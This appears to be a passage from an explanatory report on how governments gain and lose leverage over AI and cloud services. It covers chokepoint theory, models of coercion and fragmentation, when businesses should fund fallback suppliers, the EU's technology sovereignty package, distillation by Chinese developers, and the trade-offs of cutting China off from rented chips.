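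Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, looked at networks instead of pairs of countries. Payments and internet traffic pass through a few hubs, and a government with authority over a hub can gain two powers. It can collect information about everyone who uses the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also shut others out of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. The United States and its allies had both powers over SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries banks' payment messages. On the internet, Washington could spy through American companies but had no legal way to make them exclude other countries. Its position on Chinese cloud customers was similar until the November 2026 rule on remote access.

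A threat alone can make a country look for alternatives. In 2014 Western politicians discussed excluding Russia from SWIFT over Ukraine. They didn't do so then, but President Putin said that more and more countries wanted to depend less on the dollar and that the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on". In 2018 Washington barred the Chinese equipment maker ZTE from buying American parts, and Beijing began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. Farrell and Newman thought the United States had more to fear from its allies, because Western European governments control some hubs themselves and could credibly build others.

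### Why a country might refuse a good service

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) modeled this feedback mathematically in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*. In the model, governments first decide how far to let their companies depend on a dominant country's services. The dominant country then makes a demand, backed by the threat of a cut-off, and each foreign company complies if that costs it less than losing the service. This is the rule *C* < *L* from the first section, except that governments now anticipate the demand.

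An example shows why a government might refuse the service altogether. Suppose American cloud services would be worth 100 a year to a country. If it used only its own cloud companies, they would grow and be worth 60. If it rents from the Americans, its own companies stay small and would be worth only 40 after a cut-off. Washington can then demand up to 60 for continued access, which leaves the country with 40. The country does better to keep American clouds out from the start and get 60. Washington then gets nothing, and the two countries together are 40 worse off than if they had traded.

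If a service is more useful when more countries use it, each country that leaves makes it less attractive to the rest, so the waste can spread. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop".

A dominant country can avoid this problem by limiting its own demands in advance. If Washington could commit to never asking for more than 20, the country would rent American clouds and keep 80, and Washington would get 20 instead of nothing. Clayton and colleagues suggest that great powers may support bodies such as the World Trade Organization partly for this reason. By the same logic, Commerce Secretary Lutnick made a mistake when he lifted the June order against Anthropic but kept the right to restore it without saying what would trigger that. The November rule is better in this respect because it gives data centers a number to plan around. But the export bureau also claimed that some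 earlier rentals had been illegal, so companies have less reason to trust the new number.

The country in the example bans American clouds completely because it expects Washington to take everything it can. In the fuller version of the model, countries generally just shift away from the dominant supplier. Governments in the model also decide how much their companies depend on that supplier, and the companies would choose differently on their own. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (2026) explains that private companies consider the wider consequences of giving in less than their governments do. A French retailer that rents from Amazon helps to keep French cloud companies small but bears little of the resulting harm.

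### How much a small alternative helps

When a dominant country withholds a product, buyers have to make do with the remaining foreign suppliers, which has the same effect as a rise in the price of imports. In Clayton and colleagues' model the price is multiplied by

[1 ÷ (1 − *w*)]<sup>1 ÷ (*e* − 1)</sup>

where *w* is the dominant country's share of the imports and *e* measures how easily buyers can replace one country's version with another's. Clayton and colleagues set *e* at 1.78 for financial services, which are hard to replace, and at 6 for everything else.

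| Dominant country's share of imports | Price multiplied by: financial services | Price multiplied by: other goods and services |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 80% | 7.9 | 1.4 |
| 85% | 11 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 19 | 1.6 |
| 95% | 47 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 367 | 2.5 |

For services that are hard to replace, most of the power comes from the last few percentage points of market share. A country that reduces its dependence from 95% to 85% faces an 11-fold price rise instead of a 47-fold one. Clayton and colleagues conclude that another supplier with only 10% of the market would let a small or medium-sized country resist much of the pressure. The new supplier wouldn't gain the same power, because its customers could go back to the old one.

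Hosted models are near the top of this scale because three American developers receive 95% of American businesses' API spending. Cloud services are lower because Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 70% of the EU market and European providers 13%, according to Digital Magazin's *Cloud* (2026), a German trade article that cites a European Parliament study. If the formula holds for AI, a modest shift to other models would greatly reduce Washington's leverage.

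The formula probably understates how hard escape would be in AI, though. A supplier with a tenth of the market could take in the customers of one small country, but it couldn't serve all of Europe while AI chips are scarce. The model also assumes companies have time to rearrange their purchases, so it leaves out the losses of the first weeks, which made up most of the cost of a sudden cut-off in the earlier examples.

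### When a business should pay for a fallback

A business can protect itself with a fallback, such as a tested copy of its software on another supplier's service. Let *F* be what the fallback costs each year, *A* the loss it would avoid in a cut-off, and *p* the chance of a cut-off in any year. The fallback is worth buying when

*p* × *A* > *F*

For example, a bank might stand to lose $50 million in a cut-off and be able to avoid the loss with a fallback costing $4 million a year. It should buy the fallback if it thinks the yearly chance of a cut-off is above 8% (4 ÷ 50). At 2%, the fallback would save it only $1 million a year on average. If news of the shutdown in June 2026 raised its estimate to 10%, the average saving rose to $5 million, so it should now buy. Its supplier would then lose most of its leverage over the bank, even if that supplier had nothing to do with the shutdown.

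Reassurance won't necessarily restore that hold. Suppose the $4 million consists of $3 million a year for five years to build the fallback and $1 million a year to maintain it. Once the bank has built the fallback, only the maintenance cost matters, and the bank will keep it as long as the chance of a cut-off is above 2%. Lowering the bank's estimate from 10% to 5% would have prevented the purchase, but it won't persuade the bank to give up a fallback it already has. One customer's purchase can also encourage others. If enough businesses buy fallbacks for providers to halve the price, the threshold for buying one falls to 4%.

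A fallback only helps if it keeps working when the main service is cut off. The June order covered only Anthropic's two newest models, so a customer with a tested OpenAI account was well protected. That account would be useless if the US government cut Europe off from every American developer. A bank that puts the chance of this at 1% should pay at most $500,000 a year for a fallback outside American control, even if it would work perfectly. Many European businesses can therefore take the June order seriously and still reasonably respond by adding a second American supplier.

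### What Europe said and what it did

After the shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model, former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia and Britain. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology regulation, who said of the dependence that "we have always known, but never really felt" it. In terms of the rule, Europe's loss from a cut-off was the same as before, but people now thought a cut-off more likely.

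The European Commission published the EU's main policy, its technology sovereignty package, on June 3, nine days before the order to Anthropic, so it wasn't a response to the shutdown. The package includes a Chips Act and a Cloud and AI Development Act, the second of which aims to triple the EU's data center capacity in five to seven years. Earlier disputes had worried politicians. Key4biz's *Cloud e AI, la bozza di relazione congiunta all'Europarlamento* reports that Reinier van Lanschot, one of the two members steering the cloud act through Parliament, warned that someone else could switch off Europe's critical systems, "today a court", tomorrow perhaps a ministry or a hospital. He seems to mean the disputed loss of the International Criminal Court prosecutor's email account, which has made a cut-off seem more likely, whoever caused it.

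The cloud act would sort services for public bodies into four levels of sovereignty. Digital Magazin lists the main requirements and the share of government data that the Commission expects at each of the first three levels. Those shares leave 1% for the fourth.

| Level | Main requirement | Share of government data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data stays in European data centers | 70% |
| 2 | No government outside the EU can shut the service down remotely | 20% |
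| 3 | The provider has its headquarters and owners in the EU, and its staff are European citizens | 9% |
| 4 | Further conditions, including on hardware | 1% |

Level 1 does nothing to prevent a cut-off, because an American company can still run the data center. The Commission therefore expects 70% of government data to have no protection against a cut-off, the event that alarmed European politicians in June. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened it under pressure from Washington. Belfer Center (2026), a research center at Harvard, considers the package an important step forward but says some provisions could have been more ambitious. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that other critics, mostly from outside the EU, call the act discriminatory.

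No public body has to follow these rules yet. Van Lanschot and the Spanish member Diego Solier presented a draft report on November 11. They want accredited auditors to check the levels so that providers can't shop around for the easiest label, according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs* reports that they would also extend the system to private companies' critical activities in sectors such as energy and health. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text, and Akin Gump expects adoption in 2027 (*EU Tech Package Unveiled*).

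Most of the money is also still only planned. The Commission estimates that a total of €422 billion (about $490 billion) in investment is needed over a decade, and in June it had not confirmed who would pay. On July 30 it invited proposals for "AI gigafactories", very large data centers that should attract €20 billion from the EU, member states and private investors, according to Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026). For comparison, Anthropic alone has signed contracts to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft $252 billion.

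A few public bodies have changed suppliers. In April the Commission awarded its own cloud contracts to four groups of mostly European providers. Nolan reports that the European Parliament had replaced Google's search engine with the French Qwant, and that Germany, France and the Netherlands had moved some public services off Microsoft. These changes all came before the June shutdown, and most involve ordinary office computing.

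Many businesses have stayed with American suppliers. The software company SAP wrote in June that "fully localized infrastructure may be neither feasible nor desirable". Siemens uses American and European models along with China's DeepSeek and Qwen, and Renault uses models from Google, Microsoft, Mistral and DeepSeek, according to Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*. Raconteur also cites cloud agreements that Thales and Telefónica signed with Google, but they date from May, so they aren't evidence of how either company reacted to the events of June. The experts it interviewed say that most businesses still care more about performance and cost than about where a supplier is based.

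These statements by companies and experts don't measure how much work has moved. There are better figures for American businesses, which also lost Fable 5. In Ramp's payment data, the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by about ten percentage points between April and October. The shutdown evidently didn't drive them away, perhaps because it was short and left them the older models. Foreign customers have more reason to worry, because the order was aimed at foreigners.

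### Substitutes and the American parts inside them

Open-weight models are the easiest fallback, because a downloaded copy keeps working if its developer cuts off access. The popular ones are mostly Chinese, but Europe's main developer, Mistral, released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026).

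Amazon followed on December 1 with Ergo, which it presents as an American alternative to Chinese models. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85% at ten times the cost. A business that switched would have 35 failures in every 100 tasks instead of 15. It might tolerate that for a few weeks in an emergency, but the extra failures are a good reason not to switch beforehand.

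A downloaded model also doesn't improve over time, while Anthropic's customers mostly move to new versions within months. Beijing could stop Chinese developers from publishing their next models, and Washington might try to stop Amazon from publishing its own. A business that had already downloaded a model would keep it, but the model would fall behind newer ones.

It also needs somewhere to run the model, and if it rents machines from Amazon, Washington can still cut it off. A European cloud would solve that problem, but it would almost certainly use American chips. According to Mayer Brown, the EU makes less than 10% of the world's semiconductors and depends almost entirely on Asia and the United States for the most advanced ones. With a European cloud, Washington could restrict only later chip shipments. European ownership therefore protects customers well from a sudden cut-off but only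 delays the effect of a lasting one.

"Sovereign" clouds that depend on an American company offer less protection. A University of Cologne legal opinion for Germany's interior ministry concluded that the US CLOUD Act can oblige American companies to hand over data even from European data centers. Storing data in Europe with an American provider therefore leaves in place both powers that Farrell and Newman describe.

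Tan warns that American rules could push foreign data centers toward Chinese chips, though these are still too scarce to replace American ones. Checking customers costs money and drives some away, so an operator may prefer a supplier that doesn't ask for checks. This would matter most in Southeast Asia because, according to a forecast Tan cites, its market for shared data centers will grow 42% faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years.

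### When access trains the competition

Even ordinary use of a hosted model can create a substitute for it. In distillation, a developer trains its own model to copy a stronger model's answers, which can save much of the work of preparing training examples. The supplier is paid for each answer, but a better rival model weakens the supplier's threat to cut off access.

Buying a model's answers is cheap compared with training a leading model. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic traced to three Chinese developers would have cost $320,000 if each averaged 2,000 tokens at $10 per million tokens.

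In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed American official as saying Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. They have a point, since developers everywhere use it and it isn't illegal in itself, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' answers to build competitors.

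Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor among several. Their account is more plausible than the American official's, because Chinese developers also have skilled researchers and a lot of rented computing power. Neither side has published an estimate of how much distillation contributed.

Suppliers can make distillation harder by checking who their customers are, but the checks push honest customers toward the same Chinese models. Cutting off a rival later doesn't help much either, because the rival keeps the model it has trained.

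### Retaliation

A government that uses its chokepoint may provoke the other side to use one of its own. In 2025 Washington extended its export restrictions to companies majority-owned by Chinese firms already on its restricted list. China responded with broad export controls on rare earths, metals needed to make strong magnets, though Tan notes that high American tariffs were also a reason. The two governments then suspended their measures for a year. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, and American weapons makers depend on them. In Clayton and colleagues' model, when a country's market share is that high, even a small increase in it adds a lot of power.

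Retaliation makes a threat less credible because it increases the harm to the country that carries the threat out. The companies harmed may have nothing to do with AI. A ban on renting chips to Tencent would cost Oracle some revenue, but China's answer could stop production at an American car factory. Washington regained its supply of rare earths partly by suspending the new restrictions, which had been a source of leverage.

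China's controls have the same weakness as American ones. Western managers already talk of "China + 1", meaning they want at least one supplier outside China for every important part. Each time Beijing withholds magnets, paying for that second supplier becomes easier to justify.

### Whether to cut China off now or later

Opponents of cloud restrictions argue that Washington should save them for an emergency. A cut-off would work quickly if Chinese AI suddenly became more dangerous, but Tan argues that Washington can use it only once. After that, Beijing would have strong reason to finish replacing American technology, and Washington could no longer threaten a cut-off. The immediate gain might also be small, since INF Tech's 2,300 rented chips are enough to adapt a leading model but far too few to train one.

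A cut-off would also deprive Washington of information. American law lets intelligence agencies collect data on foreigners from American cloud companies, so the agencies may learn from rentals what Chinese developers are doing. This argument is weaker for data centers in Southeast Asia, which Tan suspects Chinese companies prefer because Washington finds it harder to look inside them.

The case for acting early is that the leverage weakens even if nobody uses it. Beijing already tells its technology companies to use more Chinese chips, and it responded coolly when Washington offered Nvidia's H200. Suppose a cut-off today would deny Chinese developers 100 units of computing power that they couldn't replace, and better Chinese chips reduce this by 20% a year. After three years, the same cut-off would deny them only 51 units. Waiting makes sense only if each unit will matter about twice as much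 by then. Computing power might matter that much more if AI had become decisive in war, but in the meantime Chinese developers would have used the rented chips to train models that they would keep after a cut-off.

Supporters of early action also say that renting undermines the controls on selling chips. A Chinese company that can rent Nvidia's best chips in Malaysia has less need to buy them under an export license, so Washington can ask for less in return for granting one. Blocking these rentals would give Washington more leverage in negotiations over licenses.

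Washington can also restrict rentals in stages. Under the November rule, the export bureau can repeat the threat at each license application. But the bureau doesn't fully control how far the restrictions go, because some chip sellers go further than the rule requires and refuse to supply any specialist cloud company with Chinese customers.

The argument for restraint is stronger for allies than for China. Beijing has been working to reduce its dependence on the United States since the ZTE ban of 2018, and one more restriction probably won't make it much more determined. European governments have only begun to reduce theirs, and their businesses still mostly buy American. Washington therefore has more to lose from an order like the one in June, which treated Britons and Canadians the same as Chinese military researchers.
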